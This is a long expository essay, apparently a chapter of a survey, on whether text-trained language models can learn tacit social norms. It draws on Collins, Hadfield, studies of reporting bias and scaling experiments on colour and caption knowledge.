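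To show that the lack of consciousness is not the problem, Collins imagines a baby who is born able to read and whose only upbringing is the internet. The baby would be conscious but would meet every opinion at once, with no family to show it which ones the people around it took seriously. Collins thinks it could form no stable picture of the world. He therefore thinks a narrower upbringing is better, whereas developers usually think the opposite about training data. He describes training on human feedback as an attempt to supply a childhood afterwards, with programmers as surrogate parents. He says that his account of how babies learn truth is speculation, and he is concerned more with honesty and morals than with manners.

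His evidence about groups is firmer. He once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one recipient remarked that he knew how to write a scientific paper. But none of them pursued it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, something about the style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like one more attack on relativity. They had learned to make such judgements largely by talking to colleagues they trusted, in conversations that no model takes part in. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria from the statistics of published physics.

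### What a group punishes

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, also thinks that norms belong to groups, but she reaches this view by looking at how groups punish. She sets it out with Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most theories are about why people comply with norms. Hadfield and her co-authors ask how ordinary people come to punish the same things, because compliance follows when they do. By punishment they mean any sanction, including mockery and criticism.

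On this account, members of a group share a way of classifying behaviour as punishable or not. A court or parliament may produce this classification, but it may also be entirely implicit. An outsider can then discover it only by watching what people reliably avoid and what happens to those who don't, or by asking members what they believe. An implicit classification of this kind is very close to a tacit norm. Bicchieri's definition, by contrast, makes expectations essential and sanctions necessary only for some people.

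Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper makes this precise. Suppose that a newcomer does not know which actions a group permits or how its members respond to the others. The newcomer is competent to within ε (the Greek letter epsilon) if, averaged over the groups it might find itself in:

value achieved by an agent that knows the group's norms − value achieved by the newcomer ≤ ε

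Here "value" includes how well the agent does its own task and the harm from any sanctions. A perfect newcomer would have an ε of zero, but no newcomer can reach zero if the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be sanctioned. Bicchieri's newcomers abroad face the same problem with prohibitions.

An agent can be competent in this sense and still have bad character, since it could avoid sanctions by breaking norms only where nobody would notice. The paper therefore defines normative compliance separately, by counting the sanctionable actions an agent takes, punished or not, and comparing the total with that of an agent that behaves as the group expects.

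Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that an agent must read a group's norms at the moment it acts, and that this ability "cannot be pre-loaded". Suppose a retailer's AI agent is choosing suppliers, and a salesperson's emails disparage a political party. One community may want the agent to ignore this, because political opinions are not a retailer's concern. Another may think firms should avoid suppliers who tolerate personal attacks. The agent cannot find the answer in a general principle, and the community may not have decided yet. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield said that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient for the same reason.

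Many norms would be hard to derive even if they never changed, because they are partly arbitrary. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) called such norms "silly rules". *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on invented norms they cannot have read about, gives real examples, including customs about headwear, the distance people keep from strangers and the words they consider rude. It adds that people punish breaches of these rules as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm.

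Silly rules can even be useful. In a 2022 simulation by Raphael Köster and colleagues, artificial agents had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry. They did better overall when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because this gave them more practice at enforcement. But even a model that reasoned perfectly about harm could not tell from that reasoning which harmless berry the group had forbidden.

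The argument from membership can now be stated:

1. What a norm requires depends on what the members of a particular group currently approve of and sanction.
2. This differs between groups, changes over time and is partly arbitrary, so nobody can work it out from general principles.
3. Members keep track of it by living in the group, where they see others corrected and are corrected themselves.
4. A model trained on text has a mixed record of many groups, which stops at some date, and no group corrects it as one of its own.
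5. So the model may know what norms people have had, but not reliably what a given group expects now.

Collins and Hadfield rely on different premises. Collins's essential premise is that members can learn a group's tacit knowledge only by living in the group. His own example of language counts against this, because if language is collective tacit knowledge, models have acquired a great deal of it without living in any group. Collins acknowledges that models are fluent, and explains that nearly everyone who writes on the internet writes fluently. On matters of substance, he says, the writers disagree and the model has no way to choose between them. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows his claim. It implies that models should do well on norms that most writers share, and badly on norms that writers disagree about or that only insiders know.

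Hadfield's version, which depends on norms being local and changeable, is much harder to dispute but has less to do with text. A person who had read everything written about a firm up to last Friday would also miss a norm that took hold there on Monday, and so would a ten-year employee who was on holiday. Both lack recent information, which a message from a colleague could supply.

### Telling the two arguments apart

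The arguments make different predictions about which norms a text-trained model will get wrong.

| Norm | Is a body needed? | Is membership needed? |
|---|---|---|
| How to open an email to a stranger | No | No |
| Where to stand in a lift | Yes | No, because the norm is old and widespread |
| Whether a particular team answers messages after six | No | Yes |
| Which way to walk round the common room of a particular care home | Yes | Yes |

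A model that failed mainly at lifts would support Polanyi and Dreyfus, and one that failed mainly at the team's messages would support Hadfield. Asking a model about famous norms is the easiest test to run, but it is a weak test of the argument from membership.

In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried their own test, based on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and a goat in each of the others. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because box B has a 2/3 chance of holding the car. Collins and Thorne added only that the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse.

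All 20 models that Collins and Thorne tested gave the ordinary puzzle's answer, which is to switch. Fourteen people also replied, and Collins and Thorne excluded two who gave no reasons and two who disputed the standard solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. One of them wrote, "It's about context, innit?" Someone who wants a goat should stay with box A, which holds one with probability 2/3.

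This striking contrast is weak evidence that the models lacked something that only members of a society can have. The people had first read an explanation of the ordinary puzzle, so the apocalypse stood out as the one new detail, while the models saw only the question. Models could also learn from text that goats are useful when the petrol runs out. One model even mentioned the survivors' limited resources before saying that the mathematics was unchanged. The models seem to have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that the familiar answer may have kept the models from using the new detail, a failure they call overshadowing.

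Collins and Thorne also expected models to pass within a year or two, either because people would discuss the puzzle online or because developers would insert the answer. Only success on a new puzzle could therefore count against their argument. Collins had already tried one on ChatGPT, in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes and so reveal where they are. Presumably nobody had written about that version, but ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

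Images and video would do little to answer the argument from membership. A recording of how people behaved in other offices last year, like a written description, is out of date and about the wrong people. It might show more of the sanctions, but only those imposed on others.

Long deployment is more promising, but Collins asks for more than Hadfield does. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among the gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did. They think something would still be missing, because the physicists had served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before joining that group, and Collins had not. On this view, exposure has to come in the right order. Collins suggests bringing up a machine in a family, as researchers tried with the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The chimpanzees did not get very far with language, but he thinks computers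 are more promising. He does not claim this would work, but he can't see how any other approach could.

Hadfield's version of the argument does not require an agent to have a childhood. Much of what the Knight First Amendment Institute paper proposes would give agents the right text at the right time, through registries, published standards and services that an agent could query about how a community would judge an action. But under its proposals, agents would also learn from reactions and take part in sanctioning others, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts the law. Otherwise, replacing people with agents would weaken everyone's reasons to comply.

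Interacting with people would help a model only if they reacted to it and their reactions could be linked to what caused them. A new colleague who is too familiar gets a cool look, and may connect it with what he has just said. A user who finds a chatbot too familiar may close the window, but so may a user who got what she wanted, and the chatbot has no way to distinguish the two.

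## The case that text holds enough indirect evidence

People who think a model can learn tacit norms from text accept that writers seldom state them. They argue that writers constantly rely on these norms while discussing something else, and that a reader with enough text can work out what the norms are. Writers also usually explain why someone left, whereas a user who closes a chatbot's window gives no explanation. When a character in a novel walks out of a dinner, for example, the author normally lets readers know what the host said to her.

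### What ordinary sentences give away

Gordon and Van Durme showed that how often a claim appears can be badly misleading. They suggested that programs look instead at four constructions in which people reveal what they take for granted. Most of their examples are about things like legs and glasses. The table pairs each construction with an invented sentence about manners.

| Construction | Original example | Social counterpart | Norm it reveals |
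|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Both my legs hurt" | "I forgot to bring a bottle" | Dinner guests bring something to drink |
| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" | "I held the door for him, but he didn't even nod" | People acknowledge small favours |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches" | "He stood facing the back of the lift" | Passengers face the doors |
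| Passing reference | "the man I met yesterday" | "My phone rang while I was waiting my turn at the bakery" | Customers wait their turn |

A presupposition is something the speaker expects others to accept already. People can only forget to do what they intended or were supposed to do, so a guest who says "I forgot to bring a bottle" treats bringing one as expected without saying so. A guest who says "I didn't forget to bring a bottle" makes the same assumption, even though the sentence is negated.

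Disappointed expectations can also reveal quantities. From "I hadn't slept in days", a program can conclude that people normally sleep at least daily. "He hasn't rung his mother since Easter" suggests that sons should ring more often than that. Nobody complains that a son hasn't rung since lunchtime, so a reader with many such sentences could narrow down the acceptable interval even though no one states it. This partly answers the argument that readers cannot learn limits that people sense but don't name. This kind of inference works better for days and weeks than for distances, because writers often mention dates but hardly ever centimetres.

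Implicit denials are less reliable because they depend on Grice's point that people mention what is worth mentioning, and a detail can be worth mentioning for many reasons. Gordon and Van Durme conclude only that pencils are probably not always blue from the sentence "Molly handed me a blue pencil". Similarly, a reader who learns that a guest wore green to a wedding should not infer a norm against green.

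A single passing reference shows only that one customer waited, but many of them together may be the best evidence of how often people comply. The writer mentions the bakery queue because the phone rang, and the phone would have rung whether or not somebody had pushed in. A reader could therefore collect thousands of queues that appear only as background and count how many include a queue-jumper. The sample would still be imperfect, because a writer who got a phone call while somebody pushed in might describe the queue-jumper and leave out the call. Gordon and Van Durme also found that even in passing references, planes that crashed far outnumber planes that landed.

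### Apologies, complaints, novels and guidebooks

An apology is unusually direct evidence of a norm. Someone who opens an email with "Sorry for the slow reply" believes the recipient expected a faster one, which is what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. Emails are dated, so a reader with a large archive could work out how long people wait before they start to apologise. This would probably make the norm look stricter than it is, since polite people apologise for delays that nobody minded.

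Excuses show which exceptions to a norm people accept, and people tend not to write these down elsewhere. "I would have come to the funeral, but I was in hospital" shows that people are expected to attend funerals and that being in hospital is a good reason to miss one. "I would have come, but there was a match on" would probably appear only in a joke or in a complaint about the person who said it.

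People reveal norms when they complain about breaches of them, and advice columns add a columnist's judgement. Suppose a reader writes, "My brother-in-law brings his own food to my dinner parties. Am I wrong to be hurt?" The letter shows that guests normally eat what the host has cooked. The columnist may ask whether he has an allergy, which would be an exception to the norm, and other readers may write in to disagree. Such columns are a good source on borderline cases but a poor one on norms that nobody doubts, such as not taking the host's spoons home, because no one writes in to ask about them.

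Novelists describe small reactions that most people would never bother to report. For example, a novel might say, "The carriage was empty, but he sat down beside her, and she moved her bag to her other side." The sentence implies a norm about leaving space between strangers, and it shows a breach and the silent sanction it provoked. Novels also show a good deal of ordinary compliance in the background. However, their manners may be a century out of date, and their characters behave badly more often than most people do because plots depend on it.

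Guides for outsiders state norms outright. People leave out what they think is obvious to the reader, so they explain norms to strangers that they would not explain to neighbours. A travel guide to Japan will tell visitors to take off their shoes at the door, and their slippers too before stepping on a tatami mat. A Japanese host would hardly need to write this to a Japanese guest. Parents and picture-book writers also state norms outright for children, who have yet to learn them.

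Each guide covers only what its intended readers are likely to get wrong. A guide to France for Belgians can leave out the norms that the French and Belgians share. Guides for autistic readers are useful here because they explain norms within the reader's own society. Temple Grandin and Sean Barron, who are both autistic, published *The Unwritten Rules of Social Relationships* in 2005. The first of their ten rules is that rules are not absolute and depend on the situation and the people involved. This is good advice, but a reader still has to learn the situations elsewhere.

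### "He paid the cashier!"

If people leave out what is obvious, a reader who finds it stated should suspect that it was not obvious in this case. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) tested this on 2,100 people in the United States, using 24 short stories about everyday activities. In one story, John comes home from the grocery store and tells his flatmate Susan about the trip. Susan then tells a third flatmate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!"

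Participants rated how often they thought John usually paid, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Other participants answered the same question without reading Susan's remark. The three experiments differed only in how she worded it. The table gives the average ratings across all the stories for actions that people normally take for granted.

| How the speaker put the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark |
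|---|---|---|
| With an exclamation mark | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| After "Oh yeah, and" | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| Plainly, with a full stop | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Readers concluded that John was less likely than other shoppers to pay, especially when Susan seemed to emphasize her remark. A control condition suggests that they drew this conclusion because the remark was redundant. When the story had already said that John was usually broke and didn't pay, the remark with the exclamation mark barely changed the rating, from 48.0 to 45.7.

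Individual readers differed in ways the averages don't show. In a follow-up study, Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) found that people with higher reasoning ability were more likely to draw the inference. A few participants seemed to draw it and then reject it.

The experiment supports the principle behind implicit denials, but it also reveals a problem for a learner. Participants changed their minds about John, not about shoppers in general, and they could do so only because they already knew that shoppers pay. In her doctoral dissertation, Ryzhova breaks the inference into steps, the first of which is noticing that the remark is redundant. A reader who didn't know that shoppers pay could not take that step. Such a reader would treat paying the way Kravtchenko and Demberg's participants treated buying apples, which nobody takes for granted. When Susan mentioned without an exclamation mark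 that John had bought apples, participants slightly raised their estimate of how often he buys them.

A learner therefore needs a way to tell what people leave out because it always happens from what they leave out because it never does. The rest of the story can help. In most accounts of shopping, nobody mentions paying, and the shopper carries the bags home and cooks dinner. In the few accounts where someone leaves without paying, a guard runs after him or he feels guilty. The accounts that don't mention payment continue like those that do, so a program will predict the next sentence better if it treats the shopper as having paid. People also fill such gaps. Kravtchenko and Demberg cite a 1979 study in which people who recalled stories about familiar activities had trouble telling the actions they had read about from those the story only implied.

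### Correcting the count

A reader who knows the mention rate for each kind of event can undo the distortion by dividing by it:

share in the world ∝ share in text ÷ mention rate

In the invented queue example, about 91 per cent of written accounts had a queue-jumper. People wrote about one orderly queue in 10,000 and one in 10 of the others, so dividing gives:

- Orderly queues: 0.090 ÷ 1/10,000 ≈ 900
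- Queues with a queue-jumper: 0.910 ÷ 1/10 ≈ 9.1
- Share of queues that were orderly: 900 ÷ 909.1 ≈ 99%

This restores the 99 orderly queues in every 100. The reader needs to know only the ratio between the two rates. Here a queue-jumper makes a queue 1,000 times as likely to be written about. A reader who put the ratio at 100 would conclude that about 9 per cent of queues had a queue-jumper, and one who put it at 10,000 would conclude that 0.1 per cent did. A tenfold error in the ratio thus produces a roughly tenfold error in the answer.

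The ratio of mentions to actual occurrences is hard to find. For crashes and deaths, a learner can compare the text with official statistics, but there are no such statistics for queue-jumping. Gordon and Van Durme suggested asking people to rate how common things are, or sampling video to catch actions too dull to write down. Either method would supply a few reliable ratios, which a learner might then apply to similar norms. Extending them this way would be risky, since mention rates differ more than a thousandfold even among causes of death.

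Another approach is to work out what writers leave out and why. Gordon and Van Durme describe research at Oregon State University that does this for facts about people. Someone who writes that a woman is a Canadian citizen will seldom add that she was born in Canada, because readers will assume it. If she was born in Egypt, the writer may well call her an Egyptian-born Canadian. A program that accounts for this habit can treat the absence of a stated birthplace as evidence that she was born in Canada. By the same reasoning, when a writer mentions a queue but doesn't describe what happened in it, the omission is evidence that the queue was orderly.

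Language models have no such rule built in. A model that has learned to predict accounts of queues will predict a queue-jumper about 91 per cent of the time. To answer correctly about real queues, it would have to distinguish how often people jump queues from how often people mention it. Text helps somewhat, because it includes diaries, surveys and remarks such as "most people queue politely", which people wrote for different reasons.

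A learner that never finds the ratio can still learn from people's complaints what they disapprove of, and it can probably also learn what never happens. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five early models trained only to predict words, comparing the probabilities they gave to pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in ranking a likely event (a nanny tutoring a boy) above an unlikely one (the boy tutoring the nanny), but still did better than chance.

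Reporting bias may explain part of this difference. Impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, are rarely reported, however much people like odd news. But people do break norms, and others enjoy writing about it, so it is harder to learn from text how often people comply.

### Norms without statements

Some researchers saw stories as a source of norms before large language models existed. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, hypothesized that a program able to understand stories could learn a culture's tacit values. Riedl explained in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) that storytellers can hardly help giving their protagonists the values they would like to see in good citizens.

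The researchers gave the example of a robot sent to a pharmacy for a prescription. If it is rewarded only for speed, it may rob the pharmacy. In Georgia Tech's announcement of the work (2016), the robot instead earns rewards for waiting in line and paying, as people do in stories about pharmacies. The program compared many stories about the same errand, worked out which events usually happened and in what order, and rewarded the robot for following that pattern.

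However, the stories came from people the researchers had asked to describe a typical errand. That request removed most of the reporting bias, because people asked to describe an ordinary trip to the pharmacy will mention the queue. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about stories that people write for their own reasons. Riedl told a workshop that the need for curated stories could be a bottleneck and that programs would have to learn from stories on the internet, according to the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). Internet stories are harder to use, partly because authors don't always tell events in the order they happened. Riedl also said that different cultures would need different agents, which raises the question of who decides what an agent reads.

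A theory from Google DeepMind describes how a mind or a program could hold a norm that nobody has stated. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as something like language models that act by completing patterns. In effect, people ask what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and then do it. In this theory, people can state explicit norms, such as laws, and have to call them to mind. Repetition builds implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, into the strengths of the network's connections.

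The paper illustrates the difference with a hungry woman called Alice at a table with an apple and a plate. A model playing Alice doesn't need a stored statement that plates are inedible, because eating the plate is a very unlikely continuation. It would need an explicit statement about the plate only if this one were edible.

Leibo and colleagues treat sanctions as information. Suppose that a is what the norm requires in some situation, a′ is a breach of it, and p gives the probability that a person will do each. Something that other people say or do is a sanction if it reverses the order of the probabilities:

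- Before the sanction: p(a′) > p(a)
- After the sanction: p(a′) < p(a)

People can learn a norm from seeing or hearing someone else punished for breaking it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave may shift. Someone who read the remark could learn the same thing. This weakens Hadfield's contrast between learning a group's norms by watching its reactions and learning them from text, at least where people write about those reactions.

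The theory also gives a reply to Dreyfus and Polanyi. They were right that people cannot list the rules they follow, but a network that learns from examples doesn't need the list. The theory does not establish that text contains the right examples. Leibo and colleagues assume that a model trained on a large enough body of cultural material is a good stand-in for the network that members of a culture share. In their formal model, everything a person observes or does is a piece of English text, so the model includes a distance of 40 centimetres only if somebody puts it into words. They also think that most of a person's basic wiring forms in early childhood, a view Collins would welcome.

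### Learning about what one has never experienced

Collins himself provided some of the best evidence that people can learn a great deal about a practice through language alone. He uses the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a practice like an expert without being able to do it. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. He and his colleagues also found that colour-blind people could usually pass as people with normal colour vision, presumably because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives.

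These results support Collins's view that the body matters less than many philosophers think, but they do not show that reading is enough. Collins acquired his expertise over decades of conversation with physicists, who could correct his mistakes, and he insists that this immersion is essential.

Studies of people born blind show in more detail what people can and cannot learn from language. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour, though they differed on some details. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows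 in size, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

The result for colour was surprising because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known the colours best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people had inferred much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, someone who knows that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can guess that it has fur, but not whether the fur is brown or grey.

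Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, replied that sighted people's language is a poor source of information about these colors. Reporting bias would explain why. Sighted people can easily say that elephants are grey, but they seldom have reason to tell one another.

A later study by the same group tested whether blind people understood how colour works. Blind and sighted participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. According to The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, both groups made the same judgements. So blind people can know that a kind of thing has a consistent colour even when they don't know what that colour is.

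The same may be true of norms. A reader who knows what funerals are for can infer that mourners should dress soberly, but not that this means black in one country and white in another. Text can still supply that detail, because people write about mourning clothes. A reader is most likely to get a norm wrong when it is one of the silly rules that Hadfield and her co-authors describe and is also too obvious to mention. A reader might also know that strangers stand further apart than friends, as blind participants knew that elephants are bigger than cows, and still be wrong about finer differences.

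The comparison makes text look more informative than it is, because blind people have much more than text to learn from. They touch cats and dogs, hear how far away a speaker is and have relatives who correct them. Kim and colleagues' study shows that people can learn a lot about appearance without sight, but it doesn't show how much they would have learned from books alone.

### Where inference must fail

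No reader can tell apart two possible worlds that would have produced exactly the same writing. Suppose that the residents of a care home always walk clockwise round the common room. Nobody has ever complained about someone going the other way, and when a new resident arrives, a neighbour steers her by the elbow. If everyone walked anticlockwise instead, the same books, letters and websites would exist, so neither a better model nor a larger collection of text could reveal the direction. If the norm had a purpose, such as keeping a path clear for wheelchairs, a reader who knew the layout of the room might be able to guess the direction, but nobody could work out an arbitrary direction without evidence of it.

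A norm is out of reach in this way only if nobody has ever reported a breach or explained the norm to an outsider in writing. Even then, a passing reference could reveal it. This is unlikely for a norm that millions of people follow, since one irritated passenger's complaint or one travel writer's explanation is enough to put it on record. It is much more likely in a family, a small office or a care home, where people correct breaches on the spot and newcomers learn by being shown. Taboos make it more likely too, because they also discourage people from explaining the norm.

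Nobody can count unwritten norms by reading, so it is not clear how many there are. Studying one also tends to put it in writing. Few people had put a figure on the distance friends keep from each other before Hall did so in 1966, and any program given his book has since been able to find it.

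## Does the distortion shrink as models grow?

A model that learns from distorted writing could repeat the distortion, correct it from indirect evidence, or make it worse. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and more training text should describe the world more accurately if the text holds enough indirect evidence, but size should make little difference if it doesn't. Researchers have tested this with everyday actions, colours, photographs and ratings of words. None of these studies tests social norms, so they apply to norms only by analogy.

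### Early models exaggerated the unusual

The first results favoured the sceptics. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, revisited Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing using three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They had each model fill the gap in sentences such as "The person is ___", and compared its score for each verb with how often Americans do that thing in a lifetime. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions are the same and grows as they differ more. Raw counts from web text scored 2.94, RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77, so all three models matched the real frequencies less closely than the raw counts did.

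The models' estimates of how often people do some ordinary things, such as blinking and eating, were more accurate than the counts from text. But the models exaggerated rare events, and their estimates for dying were even higher than the text counts. Given "The person ___", BERT assigned a probability of about 19 per cent to "wins" and "won" combined, and about 5 per cent to "loses" and "lost". The training text probably explains some of the differences between models. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people, while RoBERTa was trained on text from the web and overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

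Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a score for the next word is not meant to estimate how often something happens. But the same bias toward dramatic events appeared when models continued a story. Given a man who turned on a tap, the largest GPT-2 wrote in one attempt that water gushed out of the sink and in another that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. Given a man who received a parking ticket, two sizes of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested.

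Shwartz and Choi also tried using sentences about disappointed expectations, which should reveal what people take for granted. For example, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model has to choose whether she loses her appetite or pours milk into the bowl. If "yet somehow she did not lose her appetite" sounds natural, losing it must be the normal outcome. Adding such sentences made four of the five models they tested less accurate. The models gave good scores to nonsense, such as a cook whose eyes surprisingly did not water after he ran out of onions. They had learned that onions go with watering eyes but largely ignored the "not", so they could not use this indirect evidence properly.

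Colour allows a cleaner test, because people can say what colour things are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours. Most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" appears in Google's collection of books more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in about 6 per cent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in about 20 per cent of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. The colour that books mentioned most was right for only 44 per cent of the 198 single-colour objects. The best of the small models was right for 43 per cent, even though Paik and colleagues used the wording of the question that worked best for it on each object.

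Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They found that larger models did no better and concluded that training data mattered more than model size. In Wikipedia, for example, the most common colour for a penguin is blue, because one species is called the blue penguin. However, the text models in these studies were all small by later standards, mostly with a few hundred million parameters.

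### Much larger models got the colours right

That conclusion did not hold across a wider range of model sizes. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the colour test to models with up to 540 billion parameters, all trained only on text, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, whose title refers to Bender and Koller's octopus. After five solved examples, each model had to continue a sentence such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and the researchers took the most probable of the 11 colours as its answer.

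The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-3 on single-colour objects. A match of 1 means the model ranked the colours in the same order as the text or the human raters, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The model sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Parameters | Right colour | Match with book text | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 billion | 20% | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
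| 6.7 billion | 54% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 175 billion | 82% | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Larger versions of GPT-3 at first matched both the text and people more closely. With further growth, the match with the text stopped improving, while the match with people continued to rise. The largest version of PaLM, a Google model, reached 81 per cent. When Liu and colleagues reviewed ten of its errors, they found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

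Scale therefore overcame this form of reporting bias, at least when solved examples made the question clear. Without them, the largest PaLM named the right colour for only 53 per cent of the objects. Liu and colleagues also note that they counted only colour words right next to an object's name, in books that may differ from the models' training text. A large model might have memorised longer passages that mention the usual colour, or learned that people seldom write "most bananas are green", however often they write "green banana".

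The second possibility would help models learn norms. A model that distinguishes "most bananas" from "a banana" might also give more weight to "most people queue politely" than to any number of stories about queue-jumpers. But a model may still depend heavily on wording. Kauf and colleagues tested models from 2018 to 2023 and found that their preference for plausible events held up well when a sentence changed from active to passive, but less well when synonyms replaced its words.

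### What captions leave out

The strongest recent evidence that the distortion persists as models grow comes from vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that people who caption photographs routinely leave out position, number, time and negation. Someone who posts a picture from a match writes "at the game today!", not that 37 people are standing behind a field. Grice's maxims explain these omissions. A caption that puts a cat to the left of a dog makes readers wonder why the side matters, and whose left it is. People also seldom mention what is absent from a picture.

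To measure the omissions, Kamath and colleagues searched large collections of captions for words such as "under", "before" and "not". They then checked samples by hand, since "under" in "jeans under $25" refers to price, not position. They estimate that 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images from the web, describe a position. Their estimates are 0.1 per cent for negation, 0.2 per cent for time and 1.7 per cent for number. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent.

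They then tested models on choosing the right description of a picture. OpenCLIP is a family of open models trained on LAION, while OpenAI has not published what GPT-4o and o1 were trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. People scored 100 on everything.

| Skill | Guessing | Small OpenCLIP model | Large OpenCLIP model | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 25 | 31 | 26 | 92 | 98 |
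| Number | 11 | 43 | 60 | 91 | 88 |
| Negation | 25 | 12 | 13 | 22 | 65 |
| Before or after | 50 | 59 | 59 | 95 | 97 |

The OpenCLIP models did worse than guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions wrongly described a feature in the picture as absent, and the models matched the feature's name to the picture. Across 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and training, counting improved slowly with more computing power, negation hardly improved, and position and time did not improve. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall, which suggests that speakers of those languages leave out the same things.

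The commercial models had clearly acquired most of these skills. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored above 90 on position, but below 50 on negation. All of them date from 2024, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2024 models' success came from size and how much from data that the companies deliberately collected.

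Results from the open models provide a hint. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 38 to 62 on position when its size nearly doubled, but it barely changed on number and time and got slightly worse on negation. Molmo, about half the size of the larger LLaVA, scored higher on all four skills. Molmo's makers asked the people who described its training images to include counts and positions. LLaVA's makers asked for the same information, but got many of the descriptions from GPT-4, which often gave the wrong count or mixed up left and right.

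Kamath and colleagues then ran a more controlled test, giving people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. Under the ordinary instructions of COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, 8 captions described a position, 23 a number, 2 a negation and 2 a relation in time. When people were told to include all four, the figures were 14, 39, 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions roughly doubled the mentions of position and number but produced no negations or relations in time. People evidently could supply the missing information but saw no reason to unless asked.

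It is less certain whether the extra information improves a model. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to build a large new training set, so they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 existing examples, 39 per cent of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4, while training on the same number of ordinary examples raised it to 50.7. The gain was small, but it came from changing the data without changing the model's size.

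### Why colour was easier

Kamath and colleagues think colour is easier because it combines with objects in a predictable way. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model that has learned "black" from one can recognise it in the other. Scenes "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model needs examples of each. They give this as their reason for leaving colour out of the study, but do not test it. The explanation also fits models that process images better than it fits the text-only models Liu and colleagues tested. Those models may have relied on indirect evidence of a banana's colour, such as advice on when it is ripe.

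Some norms probably combine like colours. Waiting one's turn is much the same at a bakery, a bus stop and a ticket counter, so a model could apply what it learned from complaints about one to the others. Being late is more like "before", because its meaning depends on the occasion. Arriving ten minutes late is fine for a party and bad for a job interview, and it usually means missing a train. If the analogy holds, larger models should learn the first kind of norm more easily than the second, even where writers seldom state it.

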